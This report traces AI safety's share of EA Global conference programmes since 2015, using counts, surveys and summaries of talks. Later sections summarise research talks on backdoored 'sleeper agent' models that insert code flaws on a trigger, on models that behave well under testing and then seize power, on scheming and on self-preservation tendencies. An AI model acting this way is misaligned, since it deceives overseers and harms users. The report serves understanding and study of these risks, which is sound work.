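# AI Safety at EA Global: Its Share of Talks and Attendees Since 2015

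## What EA Global is and how AI entered its programme in 2015

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how they can help others most, and who act on the answers. In *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher MacAskill treats it as a project rather than a set of moral commitments, so members can disagree about nearly everything they ought to do. Each member chooses a problem to work on, called a cause area. The main cause areas are global health and development, animal welfare, AI safety and pandemic prevention. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), told Agence France-Presse that AI safety now gets the most emphasis (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026). He added that it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, and that global health and development has for years received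 much more money than AI.

EA Global is the effective altruism (EA) movement's main conference series. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs it, so CEA's staff choose the sessions and decide who gets in. Applicants fill out a short form about their work or plans. According to CEA's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, the conferences are mostly for people who already understand EA's core ideas well and are taking significant action on them, often as their job. The team sometimes admits people who are less committed to EA but whose work or studies would make them useful to other attendees. A ticket costs $500 by default. Cheaper and free tickets are available to those who need them, and some of the conferences ask for a donation instead.

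An EA Global lasts two or three days, usually over a weekend. It includes talks, workshops, office hours and small meetups, but attendees spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings, which they arrange beforehand through an app. Ali, in *Emergency travel funding to attend EA Global New York 2025*, reported scheduling 47 of these in three days, surely well above average, on subjects from technical AI safety research to organisational strategy. Robert Harling, who leads the EA Global programme, estimated in *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) that the 1,596 attendees at the June 2025 London conference probably had more than 10,000 meetings, or around a dozen each if every meeting was between two people. The closing session, on EA's relationship to AI safety, filled its room with a little over 400 people. The published programme, which outsiders can count, therefore covers only some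 of what people do there. Meetings can also span very different causes. MIT FutureTech (2026), a university research group, sent a team to London in May 2026 that met staff from both the World Bank and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

CEA held its first three conferences in California, Oxford and Melbourne within about a month of each other in 2015. By August 2025 it had run 24 conferences. It put total attendance since 2018 at more than 18,000, across five cities and online, though this presumably counts people once for each conference they attended. *CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026) reports 2,294 unique attendees in 2024 and 2,943 in 2025, a rise of 28 percent. London 2025 was the largest EA Global up to that point, 12 percent larger than London 2024.

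Four more conferences have followed, which would bring the count to 28. New York hosted one in October 2025, San Francisco one in February 2026 and London one at the end of May. The latest ran in New York on 16–18 October 2026, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Upcoming conferences*. Firm attendance figures for 2026 are scarce. About three weeks before the London conference, Solar (2026) wrote in *David Solar's Quick takes* that applications had already passed the previous year's total and that the event looked set to be the biggest yet. Robinson pointed to turnout in New York as a sign that EA was recovering from the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's best-known face, but the eNCA article gives no figure for that turnout.

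EAGx is a separate conference series, organised with CEA's money and support by local EA communities, who choose the speakers and attendees. The conferences aim at a broader and more regional audience, including people who are still exploring the ideas. The series began on 30 April 2016 with simultaneous conferences in Boston and Berkeley. After ten years it had reached 67 events, the largest with 935 people, according to *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026). CEA also supports one-day introductory events called EA Summits. In 2025 EAGx and similar events drew 3,238 people by Li's count, somewhat more than EA Global did, so pooling the two series would mix CEA's choices with those of many local teams.

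### AI safety and existential risk

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Its technical side includes alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The usual example is an AI that manages a paperclip factory. In the version in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the AI's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it converts the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paperclips. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, considered that particular outcome unlikely. The example is meant to show a general failure, in which a capable system with a harmless-looking goal seeks resources that people need because they would help it reach the goal. The rest of AI safety is mostly AI governance, work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

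An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. AI and engineered pandemics are two possible sources. Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a looser term for the risk of worldwide disaster, and at EA Global it mainly means AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Many people who work on these risks are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. But even someone who isn't a longtermist has enough reason to work on preventing an AI disaster if they expect one within a few decades, for the sake of people already alive.

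These distinctions affect any count of sessions. In two 2023 talks that CEA features on its website, Katja Grace spoke at the Bay Area conference on whether AI will end everything, and Kevin Esvelt spoke in Boston on screening DNA synthesis and detecting stealth pandemics. Both would count as "existential risk" sessions, but only Grace's would count as an AI session. An existential risk figure will therefore usually overstate AI's share, and by an unknown amount unless whoever did the count also lists the sessions on pandemics and nuclear war.

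Counting every session that mentions AI is also an imperfect way to measure AI safety's share of the programme. London 2025 had a session on the Digital Consciousness Model, a project on whether AI systems might be conscious, which is not AI safety in the usual sense. The organisers class career advice, community building and sessions that compare causes as cross-cause content. A career workshop may therefore belong to no cause area, even if it is full of people hoping to work on AI.

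### The 2015 panel and the quarrel over it

The first EA Global opened on 31 July 2015 at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, though people in EA generally call it the San Francisco event. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist, attended and described it in an article whose opening appears in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015).

On 1 August the conference held a panel on AI. The moderator had announced it in *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI* as a discussion of EA, "astronomical stakes" (the enormous number of people who might live in the future) and artificial intelligence. The panellists were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook; Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularised the idea of existential risk; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),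 a nonprofit that worked on making smarter-than-human AI safe; and Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla. A photograph in MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) shows Daniel Dewey on stage with them, presumably as moderator.

The moderator had asked the wider EA community for questions, and the ones people sent in suggest that by that summer AI safety had attracted money and famous names but had not yet won over the movement's own institutions. Musk had recently given $10 million to AI safety projects through the Future of Life Institute, and one person asked whether the field was now short of money or of researchers. Another asked what someone with no gift for mathematics or decision theory could do. A third observed that charity evaluators still hesitated to recommend AI safety to donors, and asked what the panellists were doing about it. Another asked why there was so little discussion of regulating,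 delaying or stopping AI development.

Matthews came away worried. In an article that August, he complained that EA had started out mostly about global poverty but was increasingly becoming a way to fund computer science research against an AI apocalypse. He thought this was because white men from the technology industry dominated the movement, so its preoccupations had come to reflect "the class position and interests of the movement's members". That line also appears in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). He reported hearing more than one attendee call global poverty a "rounding error" next to AI.

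The phrase came from a calculation that Boing Boing (2015) reprinted from his article. About 108 billion people had lived by 2015. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will reach about 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036 percent of it. Bostrom's estimate was much higher, at 10^52 lives of a hundred years each, assuming that people master travel between solar systems and learn to emulate human brains in computers. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Bostrom supposes that this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, which still leaves an expected 10^50 future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then gain 10^30 lives in expectation, far more than the few billion people alive in 2015.

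When Matthews questioned whether anyone could do much about AI risk, attendees commonly answered that even a very small chance of reducing it would outweigh all the good that poverty relief could do. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints his objection that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything." The argument supports any project with a large enough imagined payoff, however small its chance of success.

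MIRI replied later that month that it rejected this kind of reasoning too. It worked on AI because it thought catastrophe was likely if nobody tried to prevent it. Its researchers would have moved on to other projects if they had thought the danger very improbable, and it expected anyone in EA who strongly disagreed with its forecast to work on something else. MIRI also thought Matthews had misread Bostrom, who had said on the panel that the probability of making a difference on AI risk was "low". Matthews and others apparently took this to mean that the danger itself was far-fetched. Bostrom told MIRI he meant that any one person in the audience had a tiny chance of personally averting a catastrophe. He compared the work to volunteering for a presidential campaign, where one volunteer almost never decides the election, but the election is real and the campaign as a whole may well decide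 it.

This answer defends MIRI well, but it is a weaker defence of the attendees Matthews had talked to, who apparently did argue from tiny probabilities. It also shifts the dispute to the factual questions of how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether early research lowers the odds, and in 2015 there was hardly any evidence that could settle them. Ryan Carey was harsher in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*. He thought factual errors and thin background research had compromised major parts of the article, though he counted Matthews's earlier pieces among the best journalism on EA.

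Two CEA staff members published a more conciliatory reply, which called EA a "big tent" with room for people working on present suffering and for people worried about the future of mankind. They rejected the "rounding error" talk and called the dismissal of people living in poverty indefensible. They also pointed to the rest of the conference programme. Just before the AI panel, Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy, had given a featured presentation. Nick Cooney and several others had spoken on animal welfare. The two staff members wrote that people focused on AI were a minority in EA, and MIRI likewise said that most people in the movement worked on other things.

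The event also covered other topics. Jeff Kaufman gave a talk arguing that effective altruists should put global poverty first, and later posted the text as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). He had expected to sit on a panel and learned only about two hours beforehand that he was giving a talk. But listing other talks doesn't really answer Matthews's point, which was as much about attitudes as about the timetable. At least one person within EA publicly agreed with him that the movement was increasingly marginalising global poverty.

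Neither side counted the sessions, and nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the 2015 or 2016 programme by cause area. Accounts like these are therefore the only evidence of how much of the programme AI took up at the start. They show that AI had a prominent panel with a very famous man on it, and that poverty and animal welfare had their own featured speakers. They don't show whether AI took up a twentieth of the sessions or a quarter.

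## How much of the programme has been about AI

The first counts of EA Global's programme date from 2018, during an argument about the balance of causes in a new edition of CEA's introductory EA Handbook. One reader calculated that AI filled 45.7 percent of the pages in the handbook's sections on causes. Joey Savoie, a co-founder of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, thought the conference was similarly unbalanced. He added up the hours of talks that year and got 11.5 on existential risk, 4.5 on animal welfare and 3 on global poverty. He said the imbalance had been growing for several years and was keeping away people who worked on other causes.

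Savoie's total leaves out talks that could apply to any cause, such as career advice from 80,000 Hours, which helps people find high-impact careers. He thought many of these talks were about existential risk in practice. He counted talks on animal welfare in the far future as animal welfare talks. When he divided the same 19 hours into near-term and far-future causes instead, he got 5.5 near-term hours and 13.5 far-future hours. The far-future animal talks therefore made up two of his 4.5 animal hours.

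Amy Labenz, who chose the content for EA Global at CEA, replied with very different figures. She counted only talks, leaving out meetups, office hours, workshops and whiteboard sessions. She put 25 percent of the 2018 talks under AI and other existential or catastrophic risks, 21 percent under animals, 18 percent under meta and rationality, 14 percent under global health and development, 7 percent under government and policy, and 14 percent under other topics. She also shared her classification of every talk.

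Labenz's combined figures for 2017 and 2018 were 20 percent for AI and the other risks, 15 percent for animals and 14 percent for global health. They cover four conferences, three of them in 2017, so her 2018 figure covers only the San Francisco conference that June. She was still collecting speaker suggestions for London when she gave that figure. She had not counted 2015 or 2016, but she believed CEA was representing the community's interests better than it had in those years.

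Savoie's and Labenz's figures differ partly because Savoie's 19 hours cover only three groups of causes, while Labenz's percentages cover every talk. In Labenz's count, those three groups make up 60 percent of talks. AI and the other risks make up 25 percent of all talks, or 42 percent of the talks in the three groups. Savoie's figure is 11.5 hours out of 19, or 61 percent.

Labenz suspected that she and Savoie had sorted the talks differently, but they would have had to disagree about a great many talks to produce a gap this size. If she had counted all her policy talks as being about AI or another catastrophic risk, her figure would have risen only to 48 percent. Adding all her "other" talks would have brought it to 57 percent. The choice of unit probably explains some of the rest, since a long keynote counts as one talk for Labenz but may count for as much as two or three short talks for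 Savoie.

Neither method measures whether a talk was useful to people working on the cause, either. One critic complained that the main animal welfare speaker in 2016 was a researcher on parrot intelligence who seemed uninformed about animal welfare, even that of birds. A count by cause would still have included that researcher's talk in full under animals. Labenz agreed with the critic that CEA's selection of animal speakers in 2015 and 2016 could have been much better. By 2018 she was consulting about 25 outside advisers from the different cause areas.

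### London 2022 and the 2023 main stages

In 2022 a commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, claimed that AI and longtermist topics outnumbered everything else by about three to one at that year's EA Global and EAGx conferences. Another commenter made a rough count of the EA Global London programme and found 12 longtermist sessions and 9 others, a ratio of four to three. This count excluded office hours and topics that fitted neither group, such as founding start-ups.

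Only four of those 21 titles (19 percent) are plainly about AI. They are a role-play of AI futures, a demonstration of a tool for interpreting transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's language models), a talk on how worried people should be about AI, and a workshop on possible safety research projects. Other sessions on the longtermist side covered biosecurity, weapons of mass destruction, information security, a United Nations report and the search for longtermist talent. The commenter marked five of the 21 as perhaps belonging on neither side, and without those five the ratio is ten to six.

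The London titles can also be sorted into the three groups that Savoie and Labenz used. Of the titles that clearly belong to one group, seven are on AI, biosecurity or weapons of mass destruction, three are on animals and two are on global development. The first group has 58 percent of these 12 titles, but reclassifying a single session would move that figure by several points.

One of the three animal sessions, on aquatic animals, seems to have come from an effort by CEA's staff to add animal welfare content. Angelina Li, who ran EA Global's content at the time, recalls in *10 years of ea global* (2025) that the team considered several ideas before choosing aquatic animals. She then researched who worked in the area and put together a panel for London 2022. With so few animal sessions on the list, adding one noticeably changes animal welfare's share.

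Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, reported CEA's own figures for 2023. On the three main stages, 33 percent of the content was cross-cause. Of the rest, 64 percent was on reducing existential risk, 21 percent on global health and development and 15 percent on animal welfare.

The 64 percent is existential risk's share of the main-stage content that belonged to a particular cause, which was two-thirds of the total. Existential risk therefore took up about 43 percent of all main-stage content, global health about 14 percent and animal welfare about 10 percent. Existential risk's share of the full programme was probably lower than 43 percent because, according to Robinson, counting meetups, workshops and speed meetings would raise the cross-cause figure.

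### The counts on one denominator

The table leaves out content that belongs to none of the three groups and gives each group's share of the rest. Some rows add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

| Conferences | Who counted | What they counted | AI and other catastrophic risks | Animals | Global health and poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 and 2018, four events | Labenz | Talks | 41% | 31% | 29% |
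| 2018, one event | Labenz | Talks | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 2018 | Savoie | Hours of talks | 61% | 24% | 16% |
| 2023 | CEA | Main-stage content | 64% | 15% | 21% |

The share for AI and the other risks grew by 22 percentage points in five years if we start from Labenz's 2018 figure, but by only three or four if we start from Savoie's. A few borderline talks could account for an increase that small.

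Labenz worked at CEA and classified every talk, but her baseline covers all the talks, while the 2023 figure covers only the main stages. If longer talks tend to go on the bigger stages, Savoie's count of hours may be closer to a main-stage count than Labenz's count of talks is. Robinson also doesn't specify whether "content" means sessions or hours. The size of the growth is therefore uncertain, and quoting only one baseline hides how much the estimate depends on that choice.

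The baselines differ less for the other causes. Animal welfare's share fell to 15 percent, from 35 or 24 percent depending on the baseline. Global health finished at 21 percent, slightly below Labenz's 2018 figure and above Savoie's. So if existential risk did gain a much larger share of the programme, most of that gain came from animal welfare.

None of these counts separates AI from the other risks. For 2023, AI's share of main-stage content could be anything up to 43 percent.

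### How a programme tilts towards AI

EAGxCambridge 2023 is outside the EA Global series, but its organisers counted AI separately. They counted 9 talks and workshops on AI, 15 on effective altruism itself, 6 on other existential risks, and 4 each on animals, global health and biosecurity. They did not count meetups.

AI therefore had 21 percent of the 42 sessions. Of the sessions in the three groups used above, 70 percent were about existential risks, including 33 percent about AI. If AI made up the same proportion of the existential risk content on EA Global's main stages in 2023, it would have had about 20 percent of all the content on them. There is no particular reason to think the proportion was the same, but the example shows that AI's share can be much smaller than the share for all existential risks.

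The organisers hadn't planned this balance. Their internal strategy gave top priority to AI risk, global health and biosecurity, and second priority to animals, and the team's leader later wrote that they had failed to meet their ambitions for a varied programme. The leader was also in charge of content, and had to cover every cause alongside a good deal of other work. Halfway through, the leader asked a colleague from the AI safety field, who was helping with content, to concentrate on AI, which made it the only cause with one person's full attention. Shortly before the conference, the team was short of sessions and invited many people from its lists of possible speakers, which by then leaned heavily towards AI.

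The invitation figures support this account:

| Subject | People invited | Share interested |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism itself | 26 | 65% |
| AI | 23 | 39% |
| Catastrophic risks other than AI | 23 | 48% |
| Global health and development | 14 | 43% |
| Animals | 13 | 46% |

AI speakers were slightly less likely to be interested than speakers on animals or global health. AI had more sessions because the team invited more people to talk about it. If the team had invited 23 global health speakers, about ten would have been willing at the same rate of interest, instead of six. The table also suggests that cross-cause content takes up so much of these programmes partly because people who work on building the movement are the easiest to book.

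The leader advised later organisers to start early and keep checking the balance as replies come in. EA Global's programme may not have tilted in the same way, because CEA has paid staff who work on its conferences year after year, and Labenz's advisers were there to catch this sort of problem. Still, a programme can end up weighted towards AI without anyone deciding that it should be.

### The 2024 conference on catastrophic risks

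In February 2024 CEA ran EA Global: Bay Area (Global Catastrophic Risks), its first conference devoted to these risks. CEA announced that sessions would cover only AI and other catastrophic risks, along with policy, community building and similar work that could help reduce them. The programme therefore excluded global health and animal welfare as causes in their own right. People from other causes could still apply through the usual form, and their chances of admission were unaffected, but CEA warned that they would probably get less out of the conference.

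CEA's reasons included its funders' priorities and its staff's wish to try conferences on single causes. It also argued that the theme would only make an existing focus explicit, because its Bay Area conferences had long attracted mostly people working on catastrophic risks, particularly AI safety. Attendees from other causes had found these conferences less valuable because few people in their field were there.

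CEA had considered holding an AI safety conference instead. Staff expected that to attract more outsiders than a conference on catastrophic risks, which was hardly a field outside effective altruism. But nobody on the events team was an AI expert, and they felt they lacked the authority to run such a conference without a partner organisation.

The announcement got a mixed reception. One community organiser called it corrosive to the idea of a "big tent" movement, and others regretted that there might be no general EA Global in the Americas that year. (CEA later scheduled one in Boston for November.) Someone who worked on animal issues disagreed and described EA Globals as three or four barely related conferences sharing a building, which might do better apart. Another person worried that AI and biological risks were already taking time from nuclear war, volcanoes and the risk of suffering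 on a vast scale.

According to *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (2024), 820 people attended, including 47 volunteers, and 184 completed the feedback survey. Of the respondents, 37 percent rated the conference more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34 percent about as valuable and 9 percent less valuable. The other 20 percent had never attended a standard EA Global. Excluding them, about 46 percent rated the themed conference more valuable and 11 percent less valuable.

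The other measures were mixed. Respondents' average likelihood of recommending the event was 8.78 out of 10, compared with 8.54 for the Bay Area conference in 2023. Attendees averaged 6.73 one-to-one meetings, compared with 5.26. But respondents made fewer new connections, about 9 each instead of 11.5, and expected fewer of them to help their work. Some liked having so many relevant colleagues in one place, while others missed the chance to learn from people in different causes.

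Some respondents complained that the event focused too much on AI compared with other catastrophic risks. The review doesn't break down sessions by risk, so it's impossible to tell how accurate the complaint was. These respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophic risks, whereas a critic of the general programme might have expected the complaint to come from someone in global health.

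The approval figures are probably somewhat too high. Only 22 percent of attendees responded, which was below the usual rate, according to the review. More importantly, a survey of attendees misses people who stayed at home because the programme had nothing for them, and they are the most likely to have disliked the theme.

The theme doesn't seem to have drawn many new people either. About 90 percent of respondents thought they would more likely than not have come to an ordinary EA Global instead, and about half put the chance at 90 percent or higher. A couple of first-time attendees with at least 15 years' work experience did say they had come specifically for the theme. CEA couldn't tell whether the event had lost as many experienced people who work on other causes.

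### Since 2024

When CEA announced the 2024 conferences, it forecast that about half the content at London that year would be on AI and other catastrophic risks, and that most attendees would also be focused on them. It expected this to be similar to earlier London conferences, which fits reasonably well with the commenter's count of 12 longtermist sessions out of 21 in 2022. The forecast covers all content, so it is comparable to the 43 percent for 2023, not the 64 percent. If a third of the London programme was again cross-cause, half of the total would be 75 percent of the cause-specific part. CEA doesn't appear to have published a count of what London 2024 actually contained.

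The Bay Area conference went back to having no theme in 2025. The change was quiet enough that a local organiser asked on the EA Forum whether EA Globals were "back to including 'everything'", because members interested in global health or animals wanted to know if they should go. The organiser was told that no planned EA Global had a cause focus and that both groups would be welcome. In the post that gave the 2023 shares, Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention across CEA's work, though he said he wouldn't be surprised if the weighting of causes changed. He sometimes worried that the emphasis on AI safety could go too far.

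There seems to be no official figure for AI's share of the programme in 2025 or 2026. *CEA is growing again* covers attendance, satisfaction and costs for 2025 but does not break down the programme by cause. *A reflection on EA Global London* mentions dozens of talks, workshops and office hours at the June 2025 conference but names only a few highlights, including the development economist Rachel Glennerster and a panel on insect farming. The organisers said they had wanted to reflect both the roots of effective altruism and the ways it was changing. AI's share cannot be estimated from these highlights because they were chosen to show variety.

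A complete agenda would allow an independent count, but CEA doesn't seem to publish a permanent one. Even the commenter who listed the London 2022 sessions didn't know of a public agenda to link to. CEA puts recorded talks on YouTube, but counting those would leave out unrecorded sessions. Workshops and meetups are probably the most likely to be missing.

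## What the AI safety speakers talked about

CEA puts only some EA Global sessions online, so its recordings are a poor guide to how much of the programme was about AI. *EAG Talks*, Bergman's podcast feed of the recordings, lists ten sessions from London 2024. One is about AI safety, and only one other, testimony from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, is clearly about a catastrophic risk. CEA had forecast that AI and other catastrophic risks would fill about half of that conference. The forecast may have been wrong, but more likely the recordings overrepresent other subjects. The presence of well-known AI speakers shows that the organisers featured AI, but not what share of the programme it had.

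Technical AI safety talks at EA Global moved from hypothetical systems in 2019 to ones that researchers could test in 2023 and 2024. Governance had already come up in 2015, when someone asked the panel about regulating or stopping AI development, and the best-known technical talk of 2019 left room for policy. The question of whether AI risk deserved attention still came up in 2023, when Katja Grace asked whether AI would end everything.

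### Christiano and the alignment tax

The 2019 talk was *Current work in AI alignment* by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. He confirmed in his post *AI alignment landscape* that he gave it at EA Global that year. The date given for the talk in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, 3 April 2020, is presumably when the transcript came out.

Christiano started from the goal of making AI go well and kept dividing it into smaller problems. He first divided it into making AI systems competent, making them aligned, and coping with their effects on the world. He called a system "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread the date is aligned but not very competent, while one that books a worse flight to earn a commission, and hides this from the customer, is competent but misaligned. Christiano expected systems to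 become more competent as AI improved, but he thought alignment was a separate problem that would probably persist.

Rohin Shah, a PhD student at Berkeley who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, agreed with this division in a comment on Christiano's post. A powerful system with the right motives would hopefully check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so its other mistakes would matter less. The weak point of the definition is the word "trying". Christiano has called the definition extremely imprecise, because it's unclear what counts as a machine's intention. A system's training objective doesn't settle the question. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people aren't trying to have as many descendants as possible.

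The second division concerns the alignment tax, which is the extra money, extra time or loss of capability involved in building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. If a company could build a system for $100 million by ignoring the system's motives, or for $130 million by making sure that the system was trying to help its users, the tax would be $30 million. The company may feel that it can't accept the tax if its competitors don't.

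According to the EA Forum entry, Christiano saw two ways to deal with this. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by speeding up work on kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by finding aligned versions of the algorithms developers already use. Reducing the tax also makes it easier to persuade developers to pay it.

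On the technical side, Christiano mostly had in mind systems that learn from data, as opposed to systems that work by planning or logical deduction. Shah wasn't sure that the upper levels of the scheme would suit those other kinds as well. For learning systems, Christiano made one more division:

- Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that rewards the right behaviour. If people reward a chatbot for answers they like, for instance, it may learn to flatter them. Christiano thought that training on human data alone wouldn't be enough, because people want good results even in cases where they can't say clearly what they value.
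- Inner alignment means making sure that the trained system really pursues that objective. A system could learn some other goal that happened to produce the same behaviour throughout training, and then act differently once circumstances changed. The methods that Christiano listed here included inspecting a system's workings and searching deliberately for inputs that make it fail.

This scheme puts policy work under both paying the tax and coping with AI's effects. Shah said better coordination could help with both. His example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Worries about publishing it had given researchers a chance to develop ways to detect machine-written text and to coordinate on when not to release models.

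Andrew Critch and David Krueger, two other AI researchers, argued that this kind of alignment leaves out an important danger, because many systems that each do what their own user wants could still cause a disaster through the way they interact. Christiano agreed that many serious problems would remain even if AI were aligned. Shah defended starting with one system and one user because that is a clear technical problem that doesn't depend on guessing what governments will do. He thought courts, regulators and other existing institutions were better placed to handle most of the rest. That seems a good reason for a technical researcher to specialise, but it assumes those institutions will keep up.

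Shah gave a similar overview of the field in "What's been happening in AI alignment", a talk available on CEA's website. Krueger later devoted a talk to his criticism, "Mistakes were made? A critical look at how EA approached AI safety", at the 2023 London conference.

### Shlegeris's plan for a company in a hurry

By 2023 speakers could point to ChatGPT and Bing's new chatbot, and Buck Shlegeris did so repeatedly at that year's Bay Area conference. Shlegeris was chief technology officer of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical alignment research. In his talk, *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023), he asked what a company should do if it were about to build extremely powerful AI and nobody had made further fundamental progress on alignment.

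Shlegeris called the company Magma, a name that Ajeya Cotra had suggested. If Magma holds its AI back, a less careful developer may cause a catastrophe, but if it uses the AI as fully as it can, the AI may seize power. Shlegeris saw options between these, including using weaker models, giving the AI less risky tasks and spending more on safety research. He was mainly concerned with a period of a year or two. AI would matter little at the start of it, and by the end the economy might be doubling every month.

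He said the obvious way to build such a system was the way companies already built chatbots. They trained a model cheaply on a huge amount of internet text, then trained it further on the work they wanted done, with people rating the results. He thought this could go badly wrong in two ways even if the model looked good. People might give high ratings to answers that had misled them, or the model might behave well while people were testing it and do something terrible afterwards.

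Shlegeris called the second failure the King Lear problem, a name he took from Holden Karnofsky. Lear hands his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have power. The problem is that anyone who wants power has a reason to behave well until they get it. Shlegeris also said he was borrowing heavily from Karnofsky's analysis of when a company should deploy dangerous AI, though they disagreed on some points. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell to find effective charities in global health, and later co-founded Open Philanthropy. In *Most important century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes, he wrote that discussions with people in EA had helped convince him that humanity faces huge risks and opportunities this century.

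To address the first failure, Shlegeris proposed using AI to help people check AI. He thought this was so obvious that companies would do it even if no alignment researcher suggested it. He also described safeguards that would stop a model from taking over even if it tried, and he knew that many alignment researchers would find this approach too optimistic. He offered no proof that any of it would work, and whether it did would depend on facts about the models that nobody yet knew.

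The second half of the talk was about choosing research. Shlegeris sorted projects by the reason for thinking that they would help a company in Magma's position:

| Kind of research | Why it might help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to go | It already works, and a developer would use it today | Training AIs to point out flaws in other AIs' answers |
| Worst-case | Once finished, it would work whatever AI systems turned out to be like | Theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center |
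| Gain of function | It produces something close to the feared behaviour in a real model, so researchers can study it | Testing models for dangerous behaviour |
| Low-hanging fruit | It is cheap and seems relevant | A quick method for finding what a model "knows" |
| Big if true | It would be extremely valuable if it succeeded | Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings |

He guessed that thinking about the future had made his previous year's research only perhaps twice as good, and said he might be wasting his time. He had spent most of that year on interpretability, which he said had not yet produced a technique ready to use. Neel Nanda gave a talk on open problems in interpretability at the London conference a few months later.

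Shlegeris soon regretted the tone of his talk. On stage he had put his overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 25 percent, adding that his estimate changed wildly from day to day. When he posted the transcript in June, he said he thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover if companies followed something like the plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He called that risk totally unacceptable. It had felt low to him because his own estimate used to be much higher and because he spent so much time arguing with more pessimistic people.

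He now hoped that people worried about takeover could aim for an overall risk of 1 percent. That would mean spreading the automation of research over about a decade instead of a year, and having much stronger arguments that the systems were safe. Still, he thought something even riskier than his plan would probably happen. His ten-year forecast runs until 2033, so it's too early to judge.

The prediction about AI checking AI has held up well. In February 2026 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Cotra about how the major AI companies all plan to use AI to help make AI safe. Cotra, who had led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024, said the crucial step was working out when people could rely on the AIs' work. Checking everything slows the work down, but checking too little may give the AIs the power to take over. Magma faced much the same choice. Companies have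 adopted the part of the plan that Shlegeris found obvious, but the part he couldn't guarantee is still a problem. Cotra also expected far more change than most people do, and saw a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers.

### From arguments about AI to experiments on it

Shlegeris had predicted that researchers would eventually produce good demonstrations of misaligned behaviour, and that cheap methods would then become more useful because people could test them on real examples. At the same conference, Ethan Perez of Anthropic showed how AI systems could help uncover risks in other systems, such as tendencies to seek power, preserve themselves or tell users what they want to hear. In Boston later that year, Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, discussed the problems of training models on human feedback.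 Such training was by then the main alignment method for GPT-4, Claude 2 and other leading models, and Casper argued that some of these models had still failed in troubling ways.

At the 2024 Bay Area conference on catastrophic risks, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic presented *Sleeper Agents*, for which his team had deliberately trained language models to behave deceptively and then tried to remove the deception with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived the safety training. Hubinger had earlier co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a theoretical paper on a closely related problem, which Shah had cited in 2019 as the kind of concrete work he wanted to see more of.

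Because the researchers put the deception there themselves, the experiment shows that such behaviour can be hard to remove, but not whether ordinary training would produce it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, took up that question in a talk at the same conference. He asked whether advanced AIs that do well in training might be doing so to gain power later, which he called scheming.

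Good performance alone can't show whether a system is scheming, because an honest system would also perform well. Carlsmith therefore had to argue from what training might reward and what goals a system might pick up during it. In the report behind the talk, he put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent, assuming that developers used ordinary methods to train systems that had goals and were sophisticated enough to scheme. That figure is a personal judgement, and Hubinger's results could make Carlsmith's question more important without answering it. So in 2024, some of the most prominent talks were still about how likely the danger was.

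### Governance on the programme

The governance talks of 2024 were more practical than the policy categories in Christiano's scheme. At the Bay Area conference, Ryan Ritterson used his work at Gryphon, a consultancy, to show how technical experts can influence public policy. According to the summary of his talk, Gryphon's work on AI safety had played a key role in informing US policy, including the then-recent executive order on AI. A speaker's own summary is weak evidence for that claim. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

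In London that year, Cecil Abungu, a PhD student at Cambridge, and Roberto Tinoco, a Colombian lawyer, argued that rules for AI can manage its risks effectively only if countries in the Global South help write them. The *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* highlighted three recordings: Carlsmith's talk, a talk on engineered pandemics, and a panel of journalists and editors on media coverage of catastrophic risks.

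At EA Global London in 2025, William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, and Fin Moorhouse spoke about the movement's relation to AI safety. Matthews had raised a version of that subject in his article ten years earlier.

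## What attendees prioritise, and whether the programme should follow them

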